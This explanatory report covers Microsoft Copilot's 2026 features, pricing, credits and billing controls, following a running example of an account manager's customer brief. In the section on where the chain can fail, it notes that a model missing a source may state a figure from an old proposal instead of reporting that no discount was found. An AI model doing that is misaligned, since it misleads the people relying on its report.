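Cowork users can also set the effort level. *(Co)work in Progress* (Grebnov, 2026) lists five: Light, Medium, High, Extra High and Max. Medium is the default and is probably enough for the Halden brief. A higher level may help Cowork reason about a complicated contract, but Cowork still won't have an email that Work IQ failed to find.

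The model choices in Chat have been less stable. Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names* (2026) reports that named GPT models disappeared from the picker around July 7, leaving Auto, Quick Response, Think Deeper and, in some tenants, Anthropic's Claude Opus. Named models were back for some users the next day. A company that tells its staff to use a particular model should check that they can all see it.

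Administrators can turn Anthropic's models on or off for Chat, according to A Guide to Cloud's *Copilot Model Map*. Turning them on also lets Copilot route requests to them automatically, so a company that blocks a supplier leaves Auto with fewer models to choose from.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a badge in Cowork names the model behind each response. The model is harder to identify in some other parts of Copilot. Office Watch complains in *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* that people who choose Auto in Word do not know which model they are getting. Knowing the model is most useful after a poor answer, because the user can then try a different one.

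### What Work IQ draws on

Work IQ has three layers: data, context, and skills and tools. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes the data layer as Outlook emails, Teams meetings and chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. Companies can add information from other systems through connectors. If Halden's complaints are in customer-service software made by another company, Copilot needs a connector or a plugin to reach them.

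Most connectors copy information into an index that Copilot can search. Microsoft's documentation also describes federated connectors, still in early preview, which read the original source in real time. These better suit data that changes by the hour, such as stock levels.

At Ignite, Microsoft further expanded the data Copilot can use. Its *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists transcripts of Teams meetings still in progress and customer records from Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. Accounting and operations data from Dynamics 365 were in preview.

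The context layer covers how people work, including who works with whom and which projects matter. It also includes memories that users explicitly ask Copilot to keep, such as a preference for the active voice, and others that Copilot infers from past conversations.

The third layer contains instructions for particular jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, and the software tools that carry them out.

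### How it selects what is relevant

Work IQ uses a semantic index, which matches text by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for Halden's discount can find an email offering the customer "8% off the list price", even though the email doesn't contain the word "discount". Copilot works from the limited set of candidates that the index returns.

Copilot has to select which company data to use because companies store far more than a model can read for one answer. According to A Guide to Cloud, Microsoft says the average Fortune 500 company stores more than 600 terabytes.

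Microsoft also says Copilot with Work IQ can reason over 300,000 artifacts, such as emails and files, every minute. It is unclear whether that figure applies to one request, one customer or the whole service. It would be small for the whole service, since Microsoft's weekly figures work out to more than 11 million emails, Teams messages and new files a minute.

### Work IQ compared with plain file access

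A model with plain access to the company's files might produce the same brief, but it would have to search for Halden, open the results, read long email threads and work out which colleague handled the discount. Each step takes time and uses tokens.

Work IQ does more of this preparation before the model receives anything. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* (2026), specialized models inside Work IQ gather the relevant material, arrange it so that agents can use it easily, and remove technical clutter such as message ID numbers. The APIs, which are interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another, let companies use Work IQ in their own agents.

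Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) reports how long the tools that Work IQ offers to agents took to run when one Microsoft employee timed them from Singapore. Three of these tools do very different amounts of work.

| Tool | What it does | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch | Reads a known record, such as the name of the user's manager | About 1 second |
| Retrieve | Searches chosen sources and returns ranked passages with citations | About 10 seconds |
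| Ask | Has Copilot plan, search and write a full answer | 22 to 34 seconds |

The employee then added a decision model called Jev to pick a tool for each question. The test used 13 of the employee's own questions, each asked three ways at the same time. The answers routed by Jev arrived first on 12 questions. The median time was 5.6 seconds with Jev and 22.3 seconds with Ask alone.

This is good evidence that a full Copilot search is wasteful for a question like "Who is my manager?", which Fetch answered identically in 1.3 seconds. It is much weaker evidence about Work IQ's advantage over plain file access, because Jev was choosing among Work IQ's own tools. Thirteen questions from one person are also too few to show how Copilot performs across a large company.

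Microsoft's broader claims have less support. Spataro wrote that Work IQ gives "accurate, efficient answers that traditional APIs can't match", and Patton called Copilot faster, more accurate and more secure than rivals that rely on connectors alone. Neither backed this up with a test. Microsoft's account of its own use of Work IQ quotes a product manager's impression that an inbox "just gradually feels more relevant".

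A Guide to Cloud reports that in Microsoft's internal testing, Work IQ was twice as fast as direct access through Microsoft Graph, the established interface to Microsoft 365 data, and used 80% fewer tokens in coding tools. A reduction of this kind is plausible because selected passages are shorter than whole files, but leaving out relevant material, such as an important email, would also reduce token use. Without the test questions and the accuracy of the answers, a buyer cannot tell whether Work IQ found the right material more often.

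### Where Microsoft IQ fits in

Work IQ is part of Microsoft IQ, a wider platform that supplies company knowledge to AI agents. Kesselman (2026), in *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ*, presented the latest version at Ignite. Nopanen (2026), in *Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't*, lists four parts:

- Work IQ covers emails, meetings, chats, files and working relationships.
- Fabric IQ covers business data and the definitions behind it, such as what counts as revenue.
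- Foundry IQ supplies knowledge to agents that developers build in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for making AI applications.
- Web IQ adds information from the web.

Petri's *Build 2026* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had already made the platform generally available in GitHub Copilot, Foundry and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists general availability a second time, at Ignite, so the November release was probably an expansion.

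For the Halden brief, Work IQ could find the email about the discount, and Fabric IQ could supply the customer's revenue as the finance department calculates it. To show why a common definition matters, Nopanen imagines a management meeting where sales reports quarterly revenue of 14.2 million, finance reports 13.6 million, a regional manager has a third number, and the company's AI agent confidently gives a fourth.

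Managers have to agree on a definition of revenue before software can apply it everywhere. In *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, Hinchcliffe (2026) calls Microsoft IQ the company's biggest bet at Ignite and argues that chief information officers must decide who controls this knowledge and who may act on it.

### Today

Home's Today view works without a request from the user. It covers mail, calendar, Teams and Cowork tasks, picks out what needs attention, and prepares drafts and proposals for the user to review and approve. On Wednesday, it might show the account manager an unanswered complaint from Halden with a draft reply.

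At Ignite, the Today feature was in private preview, available only to selected Frontier customers in the Copilot app and Outlook. Microsoft warned that the final design could change.

Frontier customers could also get a simpler feature that uses their email, meetings and chats to suggest tasks below the Cowork box. Choosing a suggestion starts the task.

Approval protects people from a bad draft if they read it, but not from missing an urgent email that Today fails to show. Until companies have tested Today on real inboxes, employees should keep checking their mail as usual.

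### Where the chain can fail

Auto may treat a difficult request as an easy one. If it gives the Halden brief too little effort, Copilot might summarize the latest email and miss a condition in the contract. Microsoft reports that its decision model averaged 78.8% accuracy across 102 benchmarks, with more than 385,000 questions not used in its training. Those benchmarks cover many kinds of decision, and the average does not measure how often Auto picks the right model in Copilot.

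The employee's experiment with Work IQ comes closer to routing in practice, although it measured the choice of tool, not of model. The earlier Microsoft-Decision-1 chose correctly on 128 of 134 questions in one set and 92 of 102 in another. At the better rate, about 96%, a task with 20 decisions would have all of them right only about 40% of the time if errors were independent. The share of failed tasks should be lower than this suggests, because many wrong choices would do little harm and an agent can check a result and try again.

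A missing source is harder to notice. If a colleague offered Halden the discount by phone and nobody wrote it down, Work IQ can't find it. It also can't find the discount if the file is on a laptop or the account manager lacks permission to open it. Copilot should then report that it found no discount, but a model may instead use a figure from an old proposal.

Signal65's *Measuring Correct Work* (2026) describes a way to measure how often a model answers a question when the documents do not contain the answer. Signal65 creates the test documents itself, so it knows which facts are absent. Companies can run a small version of this test by asking Copilot about a customer or project that does not exist.

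The brief can also be wrong because it cites a real but outdated document. A draft contract may have 10% where the signed one has 8%, and both may match the request equally well. Microsoft is working on signals that would help agents judge where data came from and how trustworthy it is. Until those are available, the account manager should name the signed contract in her request or check the cited file.

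Information about people goes out of date too. Microsoft's *Copilot that understands your organization* (2026) acknowledges that answers about an organization can fall short when data about its people is limited. If the company directory still lists Halden's former account manager as current, Copilot may recommend asking someone who left the team months ago.

Work IQ can also supply irrelevant material. The brief might include emails about another customer with a similar name, or Copilot might apply a preference it inferred from an unrelated project. Projects, a feature of Home that became generally available at Ignite, reduces this risk. The account manager can put the Halden contract, complaints and instructions in one project. Copilot draws on those first and then on her wider Microsoft 365 data, so irrelevant material can still get in.

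## Code, Autopilot and shared workspaces

The account manager's brief is finished once she has checked it, but the Halden renewal may take months and involve several people. She might want a tracker of contracts about to end, an agent that chases late replies, a shared space for the team and a quick way to update the customer's record. Microsoft offers Code, Autopilot, Workspaces and plugins for these jobs. Most of what is known about them comes from Microsoft's own descriptions and demonstrations, because few customers appear to have described using them so far.

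### How Code builds an app

People start in Code by describing what they want. The account manager might ask for a tracker that shows each contract's end date, owner and discount, with a red flag on any that end within 60 days. Copilot writes the program, then she tries it and asks for changes in plain language. Millward says users can also make automations and widgets that stay on the desktop.

Code uses the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot, which is for software developers. Niiranen (2026), in *Copilot as a platform*, says the shared part is the harness, the software that guides the model through a job. Unlike developers, many people who use Code can't read the code it writes, so they have to judge an app by what it does.

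Three invented contracts make a good test. On December 1, a 60-day limit falls on January 30, so the account manager can enter one contract that ends on January 29, one that ends on February 15 and one that ended on November 20. The January contract should turn red and the February one shouldn't. Her request doesn't cover contracts that have already expired, so the November one shows how Copilot handles a case she didn't specify.

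For one person with 20 contracts, an Excel table with a color rule would do the same job and be easier to correct. An app makes more sense when eight colleagues enter updates through a form, or when the tracker has to collect complaints from another system.

Microsoft had tried this before with its App Builder agent, which Niiranen, an independent consultant, dismisses as little more than a demo. Two weeks before the company announced Code, *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio* (Cunningham, 2026) introduced another way to build apps through conversation. Niiranen tried an early version and concluded that Microsoft had now built "something sensible behind the UI layer", the screens that users see. He expects Code to become Microsoft's main tool for making these apps, but for now employees may find that both Code and Cowork can build the same tracker.

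### Where the app runs

Constantin reported in September that the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do, and that a company can host the app in its own tenant. Once the account manager shares her tracker, somebody has to keep it running, decide who can open it and connect it to company data. Copilot Managed Runtime handles much of that work.

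Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* (2026) describes how Microsoft hosts the apps and adds capacity when needed, while the IT department limits the data and services each app can reach. Colleagues sign in through Entra, Microsoft's system for work accounts, and administrators can see all the published apps in one list.

Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows* describes building, previewing and deploying an app as separate steps. The account manager can therefore add a column for contract value while her colleagues keep using the published tracker, and release the new version when it works. The service stores the code in Git, which developers use to track changes to software. Companies with GitHub Enterprise can connect their own code repositories, which should make it easier for a professional developer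 to take over an app that has become important.

To store data such as the tracker's dates and status updates, apps can already connect to SharePoint and to Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications. At Ignite, Microsoft added a preview of storage in Fabric, its data platform.

Managed Runtime also hosts apps that people build with other companies' tools. Niiranen considers this its real purpose, and asks whether customers will move apps they made with Lovable, a competing app builder, to Microsoft's platform. IT departments have good reason to want this, since they could then manage all these apps in one place. But secure hosting doesn't make an app correct. If the tracker skips expired contracts, everyone on the team gets the same incomplete list.

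Microsoft's announcement quotes two companies, but neither describes an app that its employees use every day. An executive at Manus, which supplies an AI agent, described a plan in which apps built with Manus "will run" in customers' own Microsoft environments. An IT architect at Qualcomm praised a command-line tool for building agents in Copilot Studio, which is a different product from Code.

### Giving Autopilot a name, role and goal

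An app made with Code follows fixed rules, while Autopilot works out how to pursue a goal. The account manager could name her Autopilot Robin, make it her renewals assistant and tell it to keep the Halden renewal on schedule.

Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) shows how to set up Autopilot. The user selects "Create your Autopilot" in Copilot, picks its appearance and name, and chooses from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns and proposes a plan. It starts once the user approves.

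Microsoft explained in October that Autopilot's identity includes its own account and mailbox. It can therefore work as a separate member of the organization, and colleagues should be able to tell its messages from the account manager's. It remembers her goals, preferences and earlier work between conversations. Its workspace consists of its own files and a remote computer in Microsoft's cloud that it can operate. This workspace belongs to one agent, unlike the Workspaces that teams share. Autopilot can also work with files on the user's own computer if the company permits it.

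### How it works while the user is away

Like Cowork, Autopilot runs in the cloud, so it works when the user's laptop is off. Users can give it routines, such as sending a status email every day, and open-ended goals, such as keeping a purchase on track. It monitors Teams channels, follows up on conversations and alerts the user when a decision is due.

In Microsoft's demonstration, Autopilot prepares an expense report by finding the receipts in the user's inbox, opening the company's expense system in a browser on its remote computer and entering each item. It asks the user before submitting the report. If it has entered an $86 dinner as $68, the user will catch the mistake only by comparing the form with the receipt. Administrators can let Autopilot act without asking.

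Autopilot works through a browser, so it can use websites that have no plugin. This is probably less reliable than a direct connection, because an agent can fail when a site redesigns a form.

*Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes another example, which Microsoft showed on stage at Ignite. An Autopilot called Sebastian prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and put them in a queue for its user to edit. Checking them at half a minute each would take 20 minutes, much less time than writing 40 replies, but someone in a hurry may approve the last 30 without reading them.

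Cowork also has Automations, which run a task at set times or after a particular event, so some recurring jobs don't need an agent of this kind.

| Tool | What sets the work in motion | Suitable job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automations in Cowork | A schedule or a chosen event | Summarizing open complaints every Monday |
| An app built with Code | People using the app, or rules in its program | Recording contract dates for a team |
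| Autopilot | A goal, a routine or a new development | Keeping one renewal on schedule for two months |

An automation is the better choice for the Monday summary because the task is narrow and easy to check. Autopilot is more useful when the next step depends on how other people respond.

### Calling on a colleague's Autopilot

Colleagues can mention an Autopilot in Teams or Outlook, much as they would a person. In Microsoft's demonstration, a team discusses a product launch in Teams and brings in an Autopilot, which drafts a document setting out the decision and books a call for the group.

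The Halden team could likewise ask Robin for the renewal date while the account manager is on a flight. It is less clear what Robin would do if a colleague asked it to postpone Thursday's meeting, since that could conflict with the account manager's goal of keeping the renewal on schedule. Teams that try Autopilot should decide early who may change an agent's plans.

### From Scout and OpenClaw to Autopilot

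Autopilot, formerly Scout, grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, according to a GeekWire report that Constantin cites. OpenClaw, which anyone can host on their own machines, can run continuously, remember context and act on a person's behalf.

It is unclear how much of OpenClaw remains in Autopilot. Niiranen calls Autopilot Microsoft's hosted version of OpenClaw and says it was earlier called ClawPilot. Quickenden calls Microsoft's approach "fundamentally different" because the company designed Autopilot around business accounts, permissions and administration. They could both be right if Microsoft kept much of the agent and changed what surrounds it.

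Accounts also differ on where Scout ran. Microsoft said in June that Scout could keep running online with the user's computer off, while *New Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) describes it as AI that ran on a local machine. Autopilot can use both the cloud and company-managed computers, so Scout may have used both too.

Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, told reporters that autonomy and flexibility make a long-running agent excellent but also "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". OpenClaw's developers are working on the same problem with an enterprise version that adds auditing and security boundaries, but in November it was still meant only for internal pilots. A company that wants to host its own agent and choose its models freely may still prefer OpenClaw.

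Autopilot reached its first Frontier customers only on November 17, so detailed customer accounts are unlikely this early. The closest evidence is from Chris Regan, whose company sells and supports Microsoft products. He told Millward in September that some clients' employees were using up their monthly AI quotas within about a week, including people he would never have expected to use agents. This suggests demand for agents, but Regan was not talking about Autopilot in particular.

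### Workspaces and the "multiplayer" Copilot

Nadella's "multiplayer" Copilot is meant to let several people work in the same space and see the results of each other's actions, much as players do in a multiplayer video game. Until now, two colleagues who asked Copilot about Halden usually did so in separate conversations, each with its own instructions and history.

Members of a Workspace share files and other references, along with what Copilot remembers about the work. A screenshot Microsoft published in November shows this memory as a list of saved preferences, key decisions and recorded tasks.

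Suppose the Halden team agrees on an 8% discount and Copilot saves the decision. A colleague who joins a week later can ask for a draft offer without knowing about the discount. If the team later changes the discount to 10% and nobody updates the saved decision, Copilot may put the old figure in everyone's drafts. Someone should check the saved decisions after important meetings.

Office and Teams already let people edit files together and talk to each other. Workspaces add an assistant with shared context, which is most valuable for long projects whose members change and of little use to two people writing a single memo.

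As context for Workspaces' wider purpose, TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) notes that most attention to AI agents had gone to individual users. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Book of News* (2026) predicts that personal agents will join shared spaces as well, and suggests that Workspaces could reduce the time people spend searching through emails, documents and meetings. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither article reports a team's experience with Workspaces.

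### What the Salesforce and Dynamics 365 plugins do

Sales teams often keep their most important records, such as contacts, deals and contracts, in a customer relationship management (CRM) system. Salesforce makes one, and Microsoft sells its own as part of Dynamics 365.

*Microsoft und Salesforce bringen das CRM in Copilot* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the Salesforce plugin is in public preview and includes more than 38 ready-made sales skills. Salespeople can use it to review their pipeline of open deals, draft a follow-up after a call and take actions in Salesforce, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* (葉, 2026). Copilot must get the user's confirmation before it writes anything to the CRM, and Salesforce's existing data rules still apply. Those rules can reject an entry with a missing date, but they probably won't catch a valid but incorrect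 value, such as a 10% discount that should have been 8%.

Microsoft assembled the Dynamics 365 plugins in stages. In October, *Microsoft Dynamics 365 CRM skills for Copilot and agentic workflows* (Rajamohan, 2026) announced 30 skills for sales, service and marketing. *Bringing CRM into the flow of work and agents into business process* (Teper, 2026) explained the same day how salespeople and service staff could find customer information and act on it in Teams. Three weeks later, *Dynamics 365 CX MCP Server* (Manchanda and Darbarwar, 2026) announced the release of a server that lets AI tools read sales data and carry out permitted actions.

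If Halden's records are in Dynamics 365, Copilot can show the account manager past deals and support tickets without making her open another program. At Ignite, *Introducing Dynamics 365 in Copilot* (Teper, 2026) called Copilot "the front door" and Dynamics 365 the "system of record" behind it. In other words, Copilot may replace some of the screens employees use, but the company still needs the CRM.

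The consulting firm Accenture is helping to design and introduce the Salesforce integration and is also its pilot customer. The Taiwanese report says Accenture has given Copilot to more than 740,000 people and has 55,000 Salesforce users. Those figures show how many employees might use the plugin but don't measure actual use. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, spoke of the value the integration could bring, but the report gives no results from the pilot.

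Sales teams can also get much of this without Copilot. In August, Salesforce (2026) launched a plugin with 37 sales skills for Anthropic's Claude. On December 2, it announced an expanded plugin for ChatGPT that lets salespeople prepare for customer meetings and update records by voice.

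## Who can use it and what it costs

A company pays a fixed price per person for Copilot, which covers Chat and the assistant inside the Office programs. Longer jobs in Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra, based on the work done. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) warned in September that these extra charges could raise a customer's bill.

### Release status in early December 2026

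| Part of the app | Release status | Required plan | Extra charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, in Home | Generally available | Copilot license for use with all company data; basic version without one | None, within limits on advanced models |
| Cowork, in Home | Generally available | Copilot license | Credits |
| Today, in Home | Private preview for selected Frontier customers | Not stated | Credits for recurring updates |
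| Office in Copilot | Generally available | Not stated for business plans | Not stated |
| Code | Frontier; general availability due in December | Not stated | Credits |
| Autopilot | Frontier rollout began November 17 | Not stated | Credits |
| Workspaces | Frontier; new functions due worldwide in December | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copilot Managed Runtime | Generally available | Not stated | Credits; Power Apps Premium includes some use |

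The most important gap is that Microsoft's Book of News, the official list of Ignite announcements, does not name the plans that include Office in Copilot (Digital Matters, *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*, a Copilot license covers Chat and Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so licensed employees can probably create and edit documents in the Copilot app without using credits, as long as they stay in Chat. For employees without a license, administrators should check whether the feature appears in their own tenant before promising it.

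Office Watch counted 215 Ignite features and found that customers could use 84 of them (39%) immediately, including those that cost extra. Some of the 84 require a particular license, and Office Watch complains that Microsoft rarely specifies which one.

### Plans and prices

Large companies pay $30 per user per month for Copilot on top of their Microsoft 365 subscription, according to the AFP report in New Vision. Jacob Andreou told AFP that companies should give this basic level of AI to everyone and the more powerful agents to their top 10% or 20% of workers.

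Businesses with up to 300 seats can instead buy Copilot Business, which Microsoft launched in December 2025 at $21 per user per month. As an add-on, it requires an eligible Microsoft 365 Business plan. Microsoft also sells bundles that combine the two, which probably explains why the trade publication CRN gives a range of $18 to $32. A Microsoft discount runs until December 31, 2026, but applies only to the first year of an annual commitment, so a firm that signs up in December should budget for a higher price in the second year.

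Office in Copilot is also meant for individual Microsoft 365 subscribers. On Family and Premium plans, only the account owner had been able to use Copilot. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft would open it to every member, with one AI allowance for the whole household. One member's heavy use could therefore leave the others with none. Microsoft had not disclosed the size of the allowance or a rollout date.

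The Book of News does not specify whether education plans include Office in Copilot. When Copilot Business launched, nonprofits could add it to their discounted Microsoft 365 plans, but Microsoft offered no nonprofit price for Copilot itself.

### People without a Copilot license

Employees can ask questions in Chat without a license, but they need one to use Cowork. Microsoft also charges for each Cowork task.

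Employees can use some agents that their company has built. A Copilot license covers running simpler agents within Microsoft's products, subject to fair-use limits. For employees without a license, the company pays in credits. Since spring 2026, Microsoft has let companies use prepaid credits in Copilot Chat without turning on pay-as-you-go billing. A department that does this can't use more credits than it has bought.

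### Regions and devices

Cowork is available worldwide, but some regional differences remain. On phones, for example, whether Copilot is available inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote depends on the market and license.

Microsoft's page on Copilot in the Office programs offers Mac users the Copilot app as a direct download, so they may not have to use the browser. Some of Microsoft's lists suggest they have fewer options.

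The licensing guide lists Anthropic's models as a requirement for Cowork, but it may predate November, when Microsoft added newer OpenAI models to Cowork. A company that blocks Anthropic's models would need to test whether Cowork now runs without them.

### What a Copilot Credit buys

Microsoft charges for AI work in Copilot Credits. Each credit costs one cent on pay-as-you-go billing, and everyone in a tenant draws on the same pool. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) explains that the price of a Cowork task depends on the AI models it uses, the company information it retrieves, the tools it calls and how long it runs. A report based on 40 files will normally cost more than one based on four.

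Microsoft divides tasks into light, medium and heavy. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output, such as a short summary, while a heavy one combines many sources and produces several documents. HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork* (2026) gives typical credit ranges for these tasks, and Microsoft's licensing guide has estimates for apps.

| Work | Estimated credits | Cost at one cent each |
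| --- | --- | --- |
| Light Cowork task | 100–300 | $1–$3 |
| Medium Cowork task | 400–700 | $4–$7 |
| Heavy Cowork task | 700 or more | $7 or more |
| Building a simple app | 250–450 | $2.50–$4.50 |
| Building a complex app | 700–1,350 or more | $7–$13.50 or more |
| Hosting a small team's app for a month | 10–50 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Hosting a company-wide app for a month | 3,000–5,000 | $30–$50 |

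The app estimates are for apps made with Cowork or Copilot Studio, but apps made with Code probably cost about the same. At these rates, the account manager's contract tracker would cost less than $5 to build and no more than 50 cents a month to host. The Cowork ranges date from June, when Microsoft based its own planning estimates on Claude Opus 4.8. Cowork has newer models now, so a company should check the ranges against its first few weeks of use.

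Chats and help with documents don't use credits, and neither do Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents. Work IQ is free when Copilot uses it, but companies that connect their own agents to it pay a tenth of a cent for each tool call, plus a variable charge for searches and reasoning.

Millward reported in September that Home, Code and Autopilot are all billed by usage. For Home, this presumably refers to Cowork, because the license includes Chat.

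Microsoft says Cowork cost 30–40% less per prompt than Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. Its staff compared 125 runs of 12 prompts, using the same Claude model in both products. They calculated Claude's cost from Anthropic's public developer prices, which may differ from what a company pays under a Claude subscription. Microsoft also left out the cost of the Copilot license and did not report which product did better work.

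### Limits on advanced models in Chat

Chat also has some limits, because a Copilot license includes only a certain amount of use of each advanced model. Until recently, a user who reached the limit could no longer select that model. Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026) describes a new arrangement, due to reach all licensed users by December. Users at the limit can switch to Auto, which costs nothing extra, or keep their chosen model and pay in credits if an administrator has set up billing. They have the same choice in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

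An icon in Chat is filled in when the current model is using credits, which Microsoft charges for, and empty otherwise. Users can type "/cost" to see details of the current session. For simple tasks such as shortening a paragraph, they can save their company money by choosing Auto.

### How administrators limit spending

Administrators control credits through spending policies in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains the setup. They choose which groups a policy covers, which services those groups can use and how the company pays. A policy can have a monthly limit for the whole group, a limit for each person, both or neither.

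A department's shared budget can run out before everyone has reached their individual limit. Suppose a sales department of 40 people has a budget of 100,000 credits a month and a limit of 4,000 each. If 25 people use their full amount, the other 15 have no credits until the first of the next month. Users can request more credits, and administrators can set up alerts that go out before a limit is reached.

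By default, policies allow new metered services as Microsoft releases them, though an administrator can turn this off. A company that intended to pay only for Cowork could find later that its employees can spend credits on other services too.

Companies that expect steady use can buy credits a year in advance. The discount starts at 5% for 300,000 credits and rises to 20% for 300 million. Unused credits expire after a year, so a company that buys the smallest package has to use more than 95% of it to save money. In January, Microsoft was also selling packs of 25,000 credits for $200 a month, which is 20% less than pay-as-you-go if a company uses the whole pack.

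### The postponed change for small businesses

Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business subscriptions on November 2, 2026, as Millward reported in *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026). Microsoft first moved the change to December 1, then on November 4 postponed it again, to between January and March 2027. The company cited feedback from its partners, the firms that sell and support its products, according to Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (2026).

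The plan covers subscriptions bought through these partners and also applies when an existing customer adds seats or upgrades to Copilot Business. Microsoft would set up an Azure subscription for billing for customers without one, so that employees could start using Cowork and other metered services with less preparation. The announced timetable covers Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, India and several other markets.

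Turning billing on costs nothing until someone uses a metered service. Each user would have a default limit of 4,000 credits ($40) a month, which the partner could change or set to zero. But a small firm without an IT department may not realize that employees can now run up charges, so it should ask its partner about the limit before adding seats next year.

Microsoft's example of what 4,000 credits buys is fairly optimistic. Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (2026) lists weekly sessions for customer meetings, inbox sorting and sales-risk reviews, plus two responses to requests for proposals and a pitch deck. If each response is a heavy task of 700 credits and the deck a medium one of 400, about 183 credits remain for each of the 12 weekly sessions. That could be enough for light tasks, but it leaves little room for a long email thread or a second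 attempt.

### What a 200-person firm would pay

Suppose a firm buys Copilot Business for all 200 employees at the $21 list price. The number of tasks below is invented, but the credits per task fall within HubSite 365's ranges.

| Monthly cost | Light use | Heavy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seats | 200 × $21 = $4,200 | 200 × $21 = $4,200 |
| Employees who use Cowork | 20 | 40 |
| Tasks per Cowork user | 10 light tasks at 200 credits | 20 medium tasks at 550 credits and 5 heavy tasks at 1,000 |
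| Total credits | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| Credit charges | $400 | $6,400 |
| Total | $4,600 | $10,600 |

These totals exclude tax and the firm's Microsoft 365 subscription. At the $30 price for large companies, the seats would cost $6,000 and the totals would be $6,400 and $12,400.

Under heavy use, 40 of the 200 employees would generate $6,400 in credit charges, more than the seats cost for the whole firm. A limit of 4,000 credits per person would reduce those charges to $1,600, but the 40 employees could do only a quarter of the work they had planned. The firm would do better to set different limits for different groups. If all 200 employees had the default limit and reached it, the credits would cost $8,000 and the total, including seats, would be $12,200.

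Buying fewer seats is another way to save. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, a Microsoft partner, told Millward that 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licenses. Miller's company sells advice on AI spending, and the figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. Licensing only the 40 Cowork users would cost $840 a month instead of $4,200, and the difference would pay for 336,000 credits. The other 160 employees would lose Copilot's full access to company data, so the firm should first find out how many of them use it.

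### Spending reports and Agent 365

The admin center shows credit use by person, group and service. Agent 365 also includes cost management for Cowork and Work IQ, which Microsoft extended to Code and Managed Runtime in September. Microsoft introduced a tool for partners, FinOps for AI, that can set budgets and compare spending with business results.

At Ignite, Microsoft opened some agent reports to customers without an Agent 365 license. The reports show how many people use an agent, how often they use it, how long it runs and how often it runs into errors. Digital Matters found that Microsoft limits these reports to "qualifying" subscriptions, and that the more advanced features still require Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7, a premium plan for large companies. It found no price for Agent 365 on the Microsoft pages it checked. Another set of reports, Agent Business Analytics, is in the Frontier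 program and requires at least one Copilot license.

An agent with 500 sessions a month may be popular, or people may be repeating requests that failed the first time. The error rate helps to tell these apart, but an agent can also finish without an error and produce a report nobody needs, so managers still have to ask users whether the results are useful.

### The Australian case over personal subscriptions

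In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary over how they told personal subscribers about a price increase when Copilot was added to their plans. A Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179, according to Neilson (2025), in *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*. Those are increases of 46% and 29%.

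The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that, from October 31, 2024, Microsoft told subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. The regulator says Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them about a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the lower price. The case is about how Microsoft presented the choice, so a win for the ACCC would not mean that the new price was unlawful.

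JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) reports that the evidence includes an email to subscribers and a Microsoft blog post. The ACCC believes many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. That is plausible for people who wanted only Word and Excel, but some subscribers may have wanted Copilot, so it is hard to estimate how many would have chosen Classic.

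The ACCC is asking the Federal Court for penalties, redress for customers and orders against Microsoft. The maximum penalty for a breach can be A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. An extra A$40 a year from each of 2.7 million customers would total A$108 million a year, although the court would have to decide how much of any increase resulted from misleading them. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

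## Permissions, agent controls and outages

File permissions, labels and agent settings control which files Copilot reads and what an agent does with them, while a credit limit only caps what an employee can spend through Copilot. Some of the file and agent controls are much older than Copilot, and companies that neglected them tend to notice the gaps soon after turning it on.

### What Copilot can read

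In Chat and Cowork, Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it. It can use the Halden contract for the account manager's brief if she can open the contract in SharePoint, but should not use it to answer a colleague in another department who can't open it.

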